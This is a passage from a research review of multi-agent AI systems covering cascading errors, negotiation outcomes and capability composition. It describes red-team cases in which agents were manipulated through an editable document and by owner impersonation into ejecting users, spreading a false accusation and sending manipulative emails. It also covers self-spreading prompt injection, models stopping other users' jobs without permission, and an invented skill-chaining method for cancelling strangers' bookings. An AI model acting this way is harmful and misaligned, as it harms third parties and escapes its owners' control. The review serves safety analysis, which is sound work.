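0.040 − 0.236 × s

where s is how far the single agent's score is above average, in standard deviations. The effect reaches zero at s = 0.040 ÷ 0.236 ≈ 0.17, which corresponds to a score of about 45%. But the 0.040 is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.074 to 0.155, so the true crossing point could be well above or below 45%. The table fits the rule only loosely. The best team still helped with office tasks, where single agents scored 62.9%, and barely helped with command-line work, where they scored 34.4%.

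Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, tested the 45% rule on customer service for an airline, a shop and a phone company. Their team of agents had an orchestrator that talked to the customer, an agent that operated the database and an agent that advised on company policy. Yang and Shi ran about 7,950 conversations with simulated customers, and 13 of the pairings of a model with a business passed their basic checks. The team did worse than a single agent in 12 of these and tied in the other. In the two pairings where the rule predicted that a team would help, the team did worse by 13 and 22 percentage points. With no limit on computing, the team at best matched the single agent, and it used 5.5 times the typical number of tokens (the small pieces of text that models read and write).

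The team had a serious handicap. Its orchestrator couldn't see the descriptions of the database tools, and the database agent carried out only about a quarter of the orchestrator's orders for changes exactly as written. Yang and Shi had planned to fix such a fault and repeat the experiment, but they didn't rerun the full set. Their results are a good reason not to use this team, but weaker evidence about customer-service teams in general.

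Many earlier studies made teams of agents look better than they were by giving them more computing power than single agents. A team of five produces at least five answers, so it's unfair to compare it with one answer from one agent. A fairer baseline is to ask the single agent five times and take the most common answer. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, checked nine studies for this problem. In data from Choi and colleagues, a single answer was right 67.0% of the time on average and a debate among five agents 71.5%, but a vote among five separate answers reached 74.7%. Across the nine studies, teams beat a single answer in 123 comparisons where a fairer baseline was also available. In 53 of those, the team tied with or lost to the fairer baseline.

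*Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (2026) reports a contrary result, though the difference is small. With comparable amounts of computing, voting reached 68.7% at best, debate 70.0%, and a group of five different models 71.4%. Some of the mixed group's advantage may come from its variety of models, and an open market would presumably provide more variety than one company's team.

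Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also proves that if every agent has the same information, a conversation between them can't add any. It can still help by giving the agents more chances to work through the problem, but one agent could use the extra computing instead. Agents with different owners often have different information, which is a reason to connect them. However, they also have to share their information and interpret what they receive. In an experiment with an open model, when each agent in a debate saw only part of the evidence, the group did worse than random guessing among four options.

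*When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (2026) reports that one agent with a library of skills can come close to the performance of a team of specialist agents while using far fewer tokens. This works less well when the library grows too large, mainly because the agent confuses similar skills. A specialist agent therefore has to offer more than instructions that somebody could copy into a general agent.

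The teams in most of these experiments had only a few members. A much larger group produced OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. According to *Avalon-M1* (2026), that group had around ten thousand agents running at once. The company's researchers chose which version of the problem each group worked on and passed insights between groups. They never tried using a single agent, so nobody knows how much the number of agents mattered. Because one company was directing its own agents, we can learn little from this result about an open network.

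### One agent each, or one for everyone?

In most of these team tests, all the agents worked for the same person or on the same problem. *Worse Together*, by Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, is closer to an agent economy because each agent has its own user and the users want different things. It compared such teams with a single coordinator that served everyone, using up to five recent models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba.

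In one test, four to 16 researchers shared a computing budget that was too small for all their jobs. The agents could start, stop and resize jobs and send each other messages. The score was the value of the finished jobs as a share of the best possible total. With Claude Opus 5, a coordinator scored 64% and a team of agents scored 30%. With Claude Sonnet 5, the scores were 32% and 12%. In another test, four programmers' agents had to get software fixes approved before a deadline. The gap was smaller there, with Opus 5 scoring 92% as coordinator and 81% as a team.

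In a third test, agents scheduled appointments at a fully booked clinic. To fit in an urgent patient, an agent had to rebook someone else's routine appointment. When the facts about a patient arrived over several calls, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol succeeded with 92.6% of patients when it acted as a coordinator but only 56.9% when it worked as a team of agents. When each patient gave all the facts in one call, the gap almost disappeared. In the last test, agents arranged group meals and trips, and one user had a special request, such as eating early because of medication. The coordinator honoured the request about twice as often as the teams did.

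The reasons for failure varied. In the computing test, many agents did nothing. As teams grew from four agents to 16, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10%. OpenAI's and Alibaba's models often stopped or shrank other users' jobs without permission, which Opus 5 never did. In the group bookings, an agent nearly always sent the special request to the agent placing the order, but that agent had the request in view when it ordered in only 47% to 67% of cases.

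Some of these problems were easy to fix. At the clinic, better instructions, including a rule not to send urgent patients elsewhere, raised the Opus 5 team's success rate from 70.5% to 95.3%. This beat the coordinator's 84.3%, although the coordinator didn't get the extra instructions. For group bookings, the researchers reran failed attempts and blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages. With Opus 5, the agent honoured the request in 73.1% of these reruns, compared with 45.5% of reruns without the block. In the computing test, adding a lead agent that ranked jobs by value let teams of four and eight beat the coordinator.

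These fixes require someone to be in charge of the whole system. The researchers acknowledge that a lead agent won't always be available in systems that arise on their own. The coordinator won't always be available either, since rival companies may not agree to share one. Comparing agents that could message each other with agents that couldn't may be more useful for deciding whether to open silos. In the computing test, messaging raised the Opus 5 team's score from 7% to 30%. At the clinic, it lowered the success rate from 81.0% to 69.5%. The clinic's agents already shared a calendar and patient notes, so they had less need to talk.

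None of this is quite a test of trade. In the computing test, for example, agents couldn't pay each other to give up a place, whereas the travellers' agents in Tomašev and colleagues' holiday example can. Payment might have helped the agents rank the jobs by value, which they were bad at, but it would also have given richer users an advantage.

### Who gets the better deal?

Even if agents trade well on average, some owners may do much worse than others. Anthropic tested this in Project Deal by running three extra copies of the market, in which the deals didn't count. In two of them, each participant had an even chance of being represented by Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead of Claude Opus 4.5. On average, Opus sold the same item for $2.68 more than Haiku did and bought it for $2.45 less. These differences are large, since the median price was $12. Opus sold a broken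 folding bike for $65 in one run, and Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38 in another.

The people with the weaker agent, Haiku, didn't seem to notice that they were getting worse deals. They rated the fairness of their deals at 4.06 on average, compared with 4.05 for people with Opus. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 11 preferred what Haiku had got them. If people can't tell when their agent is doing worse, they have little reason to switch, and competition between agents won't do much to protect them.

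The seller's agent may affect the price more than the buyer's does. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models haggle over real products such as cars and electronics, though no goods changed hands. Changing the buyer's model moved the average discount by at most 2.6 percentage points when GPT-3.5 was the seller, while changing the seller's model moved it by up to 14.9 points when GPT-3.5 was the buyer. If this holds for current models, shops would gain more than their customers from paying for a better agent. Some buying agents also spent more than their users' budgets, and some sellers accepted less than the wholesale price.

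A stronger model doesn't always get the larger share, however. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 negotiations between nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. A buyer who knew how much demand to expect had to agree on a quantity and a payment with a seller who didn't. The weakest group of models agreed to deals that lost money for one side 19.2% of the time, while the strongest group never did.

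How the profit was split depended more on which company had made the model. When a model negotiated with itself, the buyer got an average of 40% of the joint profit with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's. Alibaba's best model was very capable, but it kept only 27% when it sold to other companies' models. So Anthropic's result may apply mainly when the stronger and weaker models come from the same family.

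Instructions can matter too. In Project Deal, telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no clear effect on prices. But Liang and Xu found that telling agents how patient to be had a large effect, accounting for 90% of the explained variation in the split. The results may differ because Liang and Xu's instruction was a precise number that both agents knew, whereas Anthropic's participants mostly described a bargaining style.

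Opening offers also influence the deals agents reach. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) found that agents could work out what the other side wanted but often failed to use that knowledge, so opening offers largely determined the final deal. One sale in Project Deal fits this pattern. Opus asked $60 for a lab-grown ruby and got $65 after several agents bid for it, while Haiku asked $40 for the same ruby and got $35.

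### Would people be better off overall?

A better deal for one side is usually a worse one for the other, so it needn't increase total welfare. In the Magentic Marketplace's scoring, for example, a customer who pays $10 for flautas worth $22 to them gains $12, and the restaurant takes in $10. If the price is $12, the customer gains $10 and the restaurant takes in $12. The total is still $22, before the cost of the food. That total can rise only if purchases meet more customers' needs, but Bansal and colleagues' main measure counts only the customers' gains, so it also rises when customers merely pay less.

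Liang and Xu do count both sides' profits. Their agents reached agreement in 98.9% of negotiations and achieved 95.4% of the highest possible joint profit, assuming delay costs nothing. But they averaged about three rounds, while ideal bargainers would need 1.25. Under the delay costs that Liang and Xu assumed, the extra rounds wasted 21% to 34% of the possible profit. Those costs are a stress test and probably too high for agents that can exchange offers in seconds. The result is encouraging for trade between two parties, but in a whole economy, trade also affects outsiders, such as the employers who have to read all the extra job applications.

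Larger tests with realistic rules are rare. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) observes that economic experiments with language-model agents often use only two-agent markets with fixed rules of interaction. The simulated town is bigger, but Regmi and colleagues compared it only with other versions of itself, so their results can't show whether connecting agents made anyone better off.

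To test the welfare claim, researchers would need to run the same market with and without connected agents and compare what buyers, sellers and outsiders gain or lose. Each run would have to last long enough for prices and wages to adjust. Repeating Project Deal with half the employees doing their own haggling would be an inexpensive first test.

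## How does one agent's failure spread to others?

If a railway's agent gives the wrong time for the last train, a traveller's assistant may book a flight that lands too late to catch it, and a hotel may hold a room for somebody who can't get there. This is a cascading failure, in which one agent's failure causes failures in others, which then cause more. It can happen even when no agent has bad aims. Hammond and colleagues warn that errors that would be acceptable in isolation could compound in a network of agents.

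Failures can spread between agents through false information, harmful instructions, or prices. Agents that run on the same model can also fail together without exchanging anything. Isolating agents limits the damage from bad messages but doesn't protect them from a flaw they all share.

### Wrong information that agents take as fact

Suppose the railway's agent misreads its timetable and reports that the last train leaves at 23:40 instead of 22:40. The traveller's assistant has no other source, so it accepts the time and books a later flight. It then saves the train time in an itinerary that it shares with the agents of three colleagues on the same trip. Those agents repeat the time in their own messages. Anyone who checks now finds four agents giving the same time, although it all came from the railway's agent.

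*Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes the same factors in general terms. Agents use one another's outputs as premises, repetition makes a claim look better supported, and agents store unverified claims and reuse them later. An error in a shared file can therefore outlast the conversation it came from.

Long tasks are vulnerable even if each error stays on a single path. If a task has 20 steps, each step succeeds 99% of the time and any mistake ruins the result, the chance of success is

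0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82

If each agent gets its step right 99% of the time, a 20-step task still fails almost one time in five, and a 100-step task succeeds only 37% of the time. These figures assume that nobody catches a mistake along the way. If a check after each step caught half of the mistakes, the 20-step task would succeed about 90% of the time.

### When an error grows and when it dies out

An error can also spread from one agent to several. Suppose each failing agent passes the error to five others, and each of those accepts it with probability 0.3. Every failure then causes 5 × 0.3 = 1.5 more on average. As long as the error keeps reaching new agents, the tenth round alone adds an average of 1.5¹⁰ ≈ 58 failures. A check that stops 40% of the errors in transit lowers the average to 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 new failures per failure, so the error dies out.

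An error can cause many failures before it dies out. If each failure causes 0.9 more on average, the total, including the original, averages 1 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 10. A check that stops 60% of errors brings the total down to 2.5, so it's worth improving a check well beyond the point where errors stop growing.

Even without a check, there is a 17% chance (0.7⁵) that none of the five agents accepts the error, and about 32% of errors eventually die out by chance. A network could therefore get through several incidents unharmed and still be at risk of a very large one.

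Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, measured how errors spread in teams of agents on six popular frameworks, including CrewAI and MetaGPT. They put an outdated notice about a change of data source into the first agent's instructions, then counted how many agents relied on it. In five of the six frameworks, every agent did, even though some of those teams had a reviewer to catch mistakes.

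They also fitted a mathematical model to the spread. In each round, an agent that reads a message containing the error accepts it with probability β, and an agent that has accepted it drops it with probability δ. The fitted β ranged from 0.37, in teams where everyone talked to everyone, to 0.92, in chains. The fitted δ was never above 0.025, so agents almost never dropped an error they had accepted.

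This makes errors much harder to stop than in the example above, where each agent passes an error on only once. In Xie and colleagues' model, an agent keeps repeating the error until it drops it, and a small error grows if

β × ρ > δ

where ρ measures how densely the agents are connected. If every agent reads messages from five others, ρ is 5. With β = 0.37 and δ = 0.025, each agent with the error would pass it to 0.37 × 5 ÷ 0.025 = 74 others before dropping it, if there were that many left to convince. A check would have to stop almost 99% of these errors to bring the figure below 1. Making agents more willing to change their minds would also help a great deal, since raising δ to 0.5 would cut the figure from 74 to 3.7. Xie and colleagues describe this ratio as a rough guide and not a calibrated prediction, so the exact numbers don't mean much.

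How far an error spreads also depends on where it starts. In two frameworks where a manager agent directs several workers, an error that started with the manager reached every agent, while one that started with a worker reached 9.7% of agents in one framework and 15.9% in the other. In an agent economy, a large marketplace or a popular orchestrator might play the manager's role, and a mistake there would be far more serious than one by a single hotel's agent.

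These results probably overstate the danger from ordinary mistakes, because Xie and colleagues put the notice in the agents' own instructions, which agents have good reason to trust. When they put plain false claims into ordinary messages instead, the claims rarely reached the team's final result, although in one combination of framework and task they did 46.7% of the time. The agents also all belonged to one team with a common task, whereas an agent that deals with strangers might be more suspicious of what they tell it, or might have fewer ways to check it.

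Xie and colleagues argue that errors get harder to correct as work builds on them. Their evidence is that the team of agents had produced an average of 1.0 rounds' worth of contaminated work when a correction came at step 2, and 3.9 when it came at step 6. Late corrections do leave more work to redo, which is a problem, but this number would rise with delay almost regardless of how the agents behaved, so it isn't evidence that they resist being corrected.

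### Harmful instructions in messages and shared files

While a false train time misleads an agent about the world, a harmful instruction can make it work for somebody else. Some businesses in the Magentic Marketplace used prompt injection to do this, and an injected prompt can in principle spread by itself. Such a prompt would contain both a harmful instruction and a request to pass the whole text on. If an agent finds the text in an email or a shared document and mistakes it for a legitimate instruction, it does what the text says and sends copies to other agents, which may do the same.

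The arithmetic is the same as for errors, but an agent can email far more than five others. If it sends the text to 50 agents, the text keeps spreading as long as more than 2% of them obey it and each send it to 50 more. So the text could still spread among agents whose model resists 97% of such attacks.

*Agents of Chaos*, by Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, gives the best account of how one agent's failure might spread to others in practice. In the experiment, 20 researchers spent two weeks in February 2026 using six AI agents and trying to make them misbehave. The agents ran on OpenClaw, open-source software that connects a language model to email, chat and a computer's files and commands. Four used Kimi K2.5, an open-weight Chinese model, and two used Claude Opus 4.6.

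In one case, a researcher persuaded Ash, an agent that belonged to someone else, to help write a "constitution" for a chat server and keep a link to it in its memory. The researcher could still edit the document and later added harmful instructions. Ash refused about half the time at first, but always complied eventually when the researcher reworded the instructions. It removed people from the server and sent emails meant to manipulate another agent into shutting down. When other agents asked about the constitution, Ash sent them the link, although nobody had told it to.

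This was nearly a self-spreading instruction. Shapira and colleagues report that Ash passed on the link, but they do not report that any other agent obeyed the document. The attack also needed a person to keep rewording it, which would be hard to do for thousands of agents at once.

In another case, a researcher pretended to be Ash's owner and asked it to spread a false accusation against a made-up person as widely as possible. Ash emailed its whole contact list. It also tried to post the accusation on Moltbook, a social network for agents, but couldn't because the account was suspended. Ash contacted at least 52 agents, according to the study's log, and within minutes people in the laboratory were asking about the emails.

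By contrast, an agent refused to publish a message that would have told its readers to send out data and spread false information. The researcher tried hiding the instructions in code, putting them in an image and presenting them as system settings, but the agent recognised each attempt. The different outcomes suggest that pretending to be someone an agent trusts may work better than disguising the instructions. If so, agents will need a reliable way to verify who is writing to them, as well as models that are better at spotting suspicious text. Signed agent cards would help, but only if agents check them.

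Xie and colleagues saw a similar pattern. The false claims had mostly died out as plain messages, but when the researchers made them sound official or urgent, they reached the final result in 77% to 100% of runs in five frameworks and in 32% to 52% of runs in CrewAI.

Shapira and colleagues think prompt injection is a structural problem, because a language model receives instructions and data as one stream of text and can't reliably tell them apart. Better training can still make an attack less likely to succeed, as the differences between models in the Magentic Marketplace suggest. To stop an epidemic, the success rate has to fall faster than the number of contacts grows.

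The experiment doesn't show how common such failures are, because Shapira and colleagues only set out to learn whether they could happen. They also gave the agents unusually broad powers, including unrestricted use of the computer's command line, and ignored OpenClaw's advice not to let untrusted people talk to an agent directly. But an open agent economy would remove that last protection too, since its purpose is to let strangers' agents talk to each other.

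### Prices that react to one another

Agents can also set off a cascade by reacting to one another's prices. Suppose one hotel has better reviews than its neighbour, so its agent always charges 10% more than the neighbour. The neighbour's agent always charges 2% less than the first hotel. Each round of adjustments multiplies both prices by 1.10 × 0.98 = 1.078, so they double in a little over nine rounds. Either rule would be harmless if the other hotel kept its price fixed.

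The standard real-world comparison is the flash crash of 6 May 2010, when the Dow Jones index of large American companies fell about 1,000 points within minutes. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes the official report by the two US market regulators, which traced the trigger to a mutual fund company. At 2:32 p.m., with markets already unsettled, the company began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts (futures whose value follows the S&P 500 share index) worth about $4.1 billion.

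A program carried out the sale, aiming to sell 9% of the number of contracts traded across the market in the previous minute, "without regard to price or time". This was meant to spread the sale out, but it made the program sell faster whenever trading picked up. High-frequency traders, who use very fast programs to buy contracts and hold them briefly, bought some of the contracts and soon resold them, often to one another. According to the regulators' report, they traded over 27,000 contracts in about 15 seconds while adding only about 200 to their holdings. The program's rule counted this as heavy trading, although there were very few real buyers.

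By 2:45 p.m. the program had sold about 35,000 contracts, and buy orders had fallen to less than 1% of their level that morning. The exchange's automatic safeguard then paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and began to recover.

The trouble had already spread to other markets, because some traders bought cheap E-minis and sold the corresponding shares. Falling share prices triggered ordinary investors' standing orders to sell if a price dropped too far, which pushed prices down further. Over 20,000 trades in more than 300 securities went through at prices that differed by at least 60% from those a few minutes earlier. By 3:08 p.m. most prices were back to normal.

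In his statement *Crash Cart*, Chilton (2010), then a commissioner at one of the regulators, said there was "no one culprit". Kirilenko and colleagues found that the high-frequency traders traded in the same way during the crash as on the three days before. They and the other short-term traders together never held more than 6,000 contracts during those four days, far too few to absorb a sale of 75,000. Testing each trader's program on an ordinary day would have revealed nothing wrong, because the danger came from the size of the sale and the way the programs reacted to one another.

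The comparison with language-model agents is loose. High-frequency programs can react in a fraction of a second, whereas language-model agents often need several seconds for each message, which gives people more time to step in. The selling program was also designed to ignore prices, whereas a language model might stop if a price were absurd. The agents in Regmi and colleagues' simulated town rarely changed their prices, so a runaway price loop there seems unlikely. Agents that a company uses specifically to set prices would probably react much more.

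In other respects the financial market was better protected. The E-mini traded on a single exchange, which could halt trading for everyone at once, and no one has that power over an open network of agents. Prices can also recover within half an hour, but a hotel can't easily get back a room it has given to someone else, and a factory can't return materials it has already cut. Cascades in an agent economy might therefore be slower but harder to reverse.

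Agents can also get caught in loops that don't involve prices. In *Agents of Chaos*, a researcher told two agents to answer each other's messages, each time with a follow-up question. They continued for about an hour before stopping by themselves, and one of them set up a program to keep checking for new messages indefinitely. The researchers tried this because of an earlier false alarm, in which an owner thought two agents were stuck in a loop and hastily took one down, though a person had been prompting them all along. In a busy network, it may be hard to tell a real cascade from ordinary traffic.

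### One flaw in many agents

Agents can fail at the same time even if none of them affects another. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues call this "monoculture collapse" in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025). The analogy is to a field where every plant is vulnerable to the same disease. If thousands of booking agents run on one model and that model misreads a new date format, all of them may book the wrong day.

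Suppose ten agents each fail 1% of the time. How often they fail together depends almost entirely on how much of that 1% comes from a shared flaw:

| Cause of the failures | At least one agent fails | All ten fail |
|---|---|---|
| Separate causes for each agent | 9.6% | 1 in 100 billion billion |
| A shared flaw causes a tenth of each agent's failures | 8.7% | 0.1% |
| A shared flaw causes every failure | 1% | 1% |

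If ten agents each fail on 1% of tasks, and a tenth of each agent's failures come from a shared flaw, all ten fail together about once in 1,000 tasks. This would almost never happen if their failures were independent. Shared flaws therefore make it less reliable to use several agents as backups or have them vote. They can make a chain of agents more reliable, however, because a chain fails if any single agent does. A chain of ten agents with an identical flaw fails 1% of the time, compared with 9.6% for ten independent agents.

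Doug and Mira, two agents in *Agents of Chaos*, show how agents can share a flaw. Both ran on Claude Opus 4.6 and had the same owner. A researcher emailed them, pretending to be the owner and claiming that an impostor had taken over the owner's chat account. Both agents correctly rejected the story, and each treated the other's agreement as extra evidence. But they had checked the story by asking the account that had supposedly been stolen. If the story had been true, the impostor would have given them the same reassurance.

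A shared model doesn't always lead to the same behaviour. When another researcher asked each of the same two agents to move a file, Doug refused and Mira complied. Agents can have different instructions, memories and recent conversations, and a language model's answers partly depend on chance. The middle row of the table is therefore more realistic than the bottom one, but the right fraction could be well above or below a tenth, and it will vary by task.

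Agents would share these flaws, such as misreading the same date format, even if they were isolated. Connecting them makes the consequences worse if they rely on one another for help, since the agent that would normally help may have the same flaw.

### Agents that catch one another's mistakes

Connection also gives agents a chance to correct one another. After Mira moved the file, Doug read Mira's summary of the day's work and warned that the researcher had made the same request to both of them and seemed to be probing their security. Mira agreed to refuse such requests in future. Nobody had told the agents to discuss this, and siloed agents couldn't have done so. However, Shapira and colleagues found no record of the new policy in Mira's memory files, so Mira may not have kept to it. Connected agents can also pick up bad habits from one another, including ways of cheating.

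Jamshidi, Dakhel and colleagues (2026) report more systematic evidence in *Hallucination Cascade* that errors can shrink as they pass from agent to agent. They had one model answer questions on ten subjects, such as DNA and the Roman Empire, and then had one or two others revise the answer in turn, each given the question and all the earlier answers. They scored each answer from 0 to 1, with higher scores meaning that its claims had less support. In chains of three agents, the score fell from 0.422 for the first answer to 0.272 for the last. When one agent passed claims to the next, 54.6% were at least partly corrected and 7.3% got worse.

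But the improvement may have little to do with checking. Jamshidi and colleagues used three models, and their published averages imply that GPT-5.3 always answered first, DeepSeek-V3 second and Llama 3 last. Llama 3's average score over the whole experiment is identical to the average for the final answers. Llama 3 may score better on this measure and might have done as well alone. To find out, the researchers would need to change the order of the models or let Llama 3 answer by itself.

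The later agents also removed or spoiled some true claims, and the separate score for factual accuracy fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769. A single agent that could look things up in outside documents scored higher on accuracy, at 0.798, but worse than the chain on unsupported claims, at 0.333. This fits Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's proof that agents with the same information can't add to it by talking to each other. A second agent is most useful as a check if it can consult something the first couldn't, such as the railway's official timetable.

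Checks also have to be able to block a message. Xie and colleagues had agents review their own work before sending it, but false claims that sounded official or urgent still reached the final result in at least 80% of runs. They also built a separate checking program. When they switched off its ability to block messages, the final result was free of the false claim in only 3.1% of runs, compared with 2.2% with no protection. In the earlier arithmetic, a check that spots 40% of errors but lets them through leaves the figure at 1.5.

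A mix of models can slow the spread of an error even if nobody detects it. Suppose again that each agent passes an error to five others, which accept it with probability 0.3. If half of all agents switch to a different model that never accepts this particular error, each failure causes only 0.75 more on average, and the error dies out. An open economy might produce such a mix, because different owners choose different models. But if most owners choose whichever model is best at the time, most agents could end up on the same model.

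Using different models helps only against flaws they don't share. Every model that Bansal and colleagues tested in the Magentic Marketplace preferred the first offer it received, so mixing them wouldn't have protected customers from a seller who replied quickly with a bad deal.

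## Can a group of agents gain abilities that nobody approved?

Connected agents can pass on skills as well as mistakes. Sharing skills is much of the reason to connect them. For example, an assistant that can't book a ferry can find an agent that can. But agents can find and combine harmful abilities in the same way.

Unsanctioned capability discovery happens when a group of agents finds and combines skills or tools and gains an ability that nobody tested or approved. Most such discoveries would probably be harmless, and some would be very useful. It's hard to block the bad ones without also blocking the searching and combining that make an open network worth having.

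### How agents find and combine skills

Agents can already share abilities as "skills". A skill is a package that typically contains a plain-language description, some code, and templates or data (*Detecting Insecure Compositions of Clean Agent Skills via Capability-Flow Graph Analysis*, 2026). An agent reads the description to decide whether to use the skill. Anyone can publish skills on open marketplaces, and *SkillProbe* (2026) cites a study that audited 31,132 of these skills.

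To see how a group might discover an unapproved ability, suppose an assistant has to get its user a room in a hotel that is full. This example is invented:

1. The assistant searches a directory and finds two services. One looks up hotel bookings by surname, for tour guides who need to check on their groups. The other makes phone calls in any voice, for people who find it hard to speak.
2. It hires both services, or copies them if their owners have published them as skills.
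3. It combines them by looking up a guest's booking, phoning the hotel as that guest and cancelling. Then it books the room.
4. It saves the method as a new skill and shares it under a name like "how to get a room in a full hotel".

The owners approved each service for a sensible purpose, but nobody approved cancelling strangers' bookings. The assistant didn't need a harmful goal, since it was only trying to get the room. Sharing the skill may be the most important step because other assistants can then skip the first three. Owners can't easily recall copies of a skill, though they can stop hiring out an agent.

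### Do safe skills stay safe together?

Marketplaces mostly check skills one at a time. ClawHub, for example, labels skills as clean or suspicious and rejects malicious ones. Both services in the hotel example would probably pass. *When Safe Skills Collide* (2026) points out that an agent has the abilities of all its installed skills at once. An agent with one skill that can only read files and another that can only use the network may be able to send private files to a stranger.

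*Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition* (2026) tested a similar pair of skills, one that finds targets and one that acts on them. Agents never did anything harmful with the first skill alone, and did so only 1.4% of the time with the second alone. With both skills, the average rose to about 34% in one version of the test and 36% in another. The rate exceeded 90% for DeepSeek-V4 but was much lower for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. GPT-5.5 had a high rate despite being newer than GPT-5.4, so upgrading the model doesn't reliably solve the problem.

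In a different test, *When Safe Skills Collide* found that the model complied most often, in 17 of 18 trials, when it had no skills installed. That test gives no reason to think that combining skills made the model more willing to comply. The likely explanation is that skills supply the means, and the model's training determines whether it uses them.

Both studies gave several skills to one agent. If an assistant instead hires other agents, each might refuse its part, which adds protection. But each also sees less of the plan. The phone agent in the hotel example receives only an ordinary request to cancel a booking.

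Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, gives a general version of the argument. Some abilities require several others at once, which one can write as a rule:

{booking lookup, calls in any voice} → cancelling a stranger's booking

When a rule requires two abilities to produce a third, two agents with one each can gain the third together, so they may manage something forbidden that neither could do alone. In Spera's example of a trip to Paris, an agent starts with two abilities, understanding the request and retrieving the traveller's profile. After applying eight such rules, it has twelve, including a discounted package that requires a flight, a hotel and insurance together. In a sample of 900 recorded tasks from public tests of tool use, 42.6% involved at least one rule that needed several abilities at once.

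The proof is simple, as Spera acknowledges, and security researchers have known for decades that people can combine harmless permissions into a dangerous one. The proof shows that a group of safe agents isn't guaranteed to be safe, but not how often such groups are dangerous.

Spera also shows that a computer can quickly list everything a group can reach, provided somebody has written down all the rules. (Spera works for an AI company and has a provisional patent on the method.) This would work well for a fixed set of software tools, but less well for agents that run on language models, because they can improvise. To write a rule covering the phone call, whoever approved the booking lookup would have had to foresee it.

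### Patchwork AGI

Tomašev and colleagues worry that the same process could go much further. None of the four agents in their financial-report example could produce the report alone, because the one that can run the analysis has no figures and the one that finds the filings can't analyse them.

Their patchwork AGI hypothesis is that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do any task people routinely do, might first arise in a network of narrower agents, none of them generally intelligent. The agents would send each task to whichever of them had the best skills or tools for it, and would divide up tasks that none could do alone. The network would not need goals of its own to count as patchwork AGI, but *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) discusses the further possibility of a "super-agent", a group with goals that none of its members has.

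Tomašev and colleagues think that how soon general intelligence emerges from a network of agents depends largely on how easy and affordable it is to connect them. If using another agent stays expensive and awkward, the network will have few links and general intelligence will emerge later. If standard protocols make it easy and almost free, the network could grow faster than anyone can build safeguards for it. They suggest that protocols such as MCP and A2A may matter as much as improvements in the agents themselves.

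The change could also be sudden. If a network already has all the necessary skills but assigns work badly, a better orchestrator might greatly increase what the network can do, even though no individual agent has improved. Tomašev and colleagues think this could happen even without an orchestrator, if agents borrow or buy skills directly from one another. The network might also hire people for narrow jobs, such as physical work, while the agents set the goals.

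High costs and missing infrastructure are probably slowing the growth of hiring between agents. A2A includes no marketplace where agents can find unfamiliar agents to hire, and agents handle only a tiny share of online purchases so far. Copying skills is easier because marketplaces for them already exist. Unapproved abilities may therefore spread through shared skills well before agents routinely hire one another.

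A patchwork AGI might go unnoticed at first because no company would announce it. Tomašev and colleagues suggest watching for several signs:

- Groups routinely solve tasks that no member can solve alone, across a wide range of subjects.
- The hardest tasks that groups can do get harder, or new partnerships keep producing new kinds of ability.
- Some agents form a stable cluster that exchanges a lot of information, which might be what they call an "intelligence core".
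- The network suddenly gets better at solving problems, especially if its agents are also gathering resources and coordinating more closely.

Some of these signs would be hard to interpret. An airline's agent, a hotel's agent and a payment company's agent might exchange messages all day just because they share many customers. Owners can also copy, delete and restart agents, so it may be unclear whether a cluster still has the same members.

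The hypothesis is speculative, and Tomašev and colleagues don't put a probability on it. A single model might become general first, since the leading models are themselves getting broader. The financial report example is weak evidence for the hypothesis, because the four agents need one another only because each lacks a tool. One agent with all the tools might do the whole job. But unsanctioned capability discovery would be a problem even if patchwork AGI never happened, because one dangerous ability that no member has alone could be enough to cause harm.

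### Why test more than one model at a time?

AI companies mainly look for dangerous abilities in individual models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, which describes the model's abilities and risks, says the company begins its risk assessment this way. The card also reports tests of teams, but these covered web research and rebuilding software. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson finds only one other multi-agent test in companies' system cards, a simulated vending business in which agents compete. Attackers have already exploited this gap in testing by splitting harmful work into innocent-looking parts and giving them to separate agents.

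*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends testing all the agents together, set up as they will be used, by letting them interact over many rounds in a controlled environment. Some failures take time to develop, so a list of test questions won't reveal them. This is good advice for a company that runs a fixed team of agents, but an open economy has no final set of agents to test. The 31,132 skills in the audit that *SkillProbe* cites could form about 485 million pairs and 5 trillion groups of three, and one more skill would add another 31,132 pairs.

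### A test with equal budgets

Testers also need to know whether a group has gained an ability or has only used more computing power, as the teams in many earlier studies did. A fair test is whether the group can solve tasks that one agent can't solve with the same total computing power.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi sets out rules for making this comparison. To show that a group is better, a tester has to give the single agent at least as much of each resource being compared, such as tokens, money, time or tool use. To rule out an advantage, the tester only has to find one single agent that does as well with no more of each resource than the group used.

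Groups are more expensive than they look because agents have to read one another's messages. If K agents discuss a question for T rounds, and each reads what the others wrote in the previous round, the discussion uses as many tokens as

k = K × T + (T − 1) × K × (K − 1) × r

separate answers. Here r is the share of the tokens in a single attempt that the model writes itself, with the rest coming from the question and instructions. For five agents, three rounds and r = 0.5, this is 15 + 20 = 35. The fair comparison is therefore with a vote among 35 answers from one agent, even though the group has only five members.

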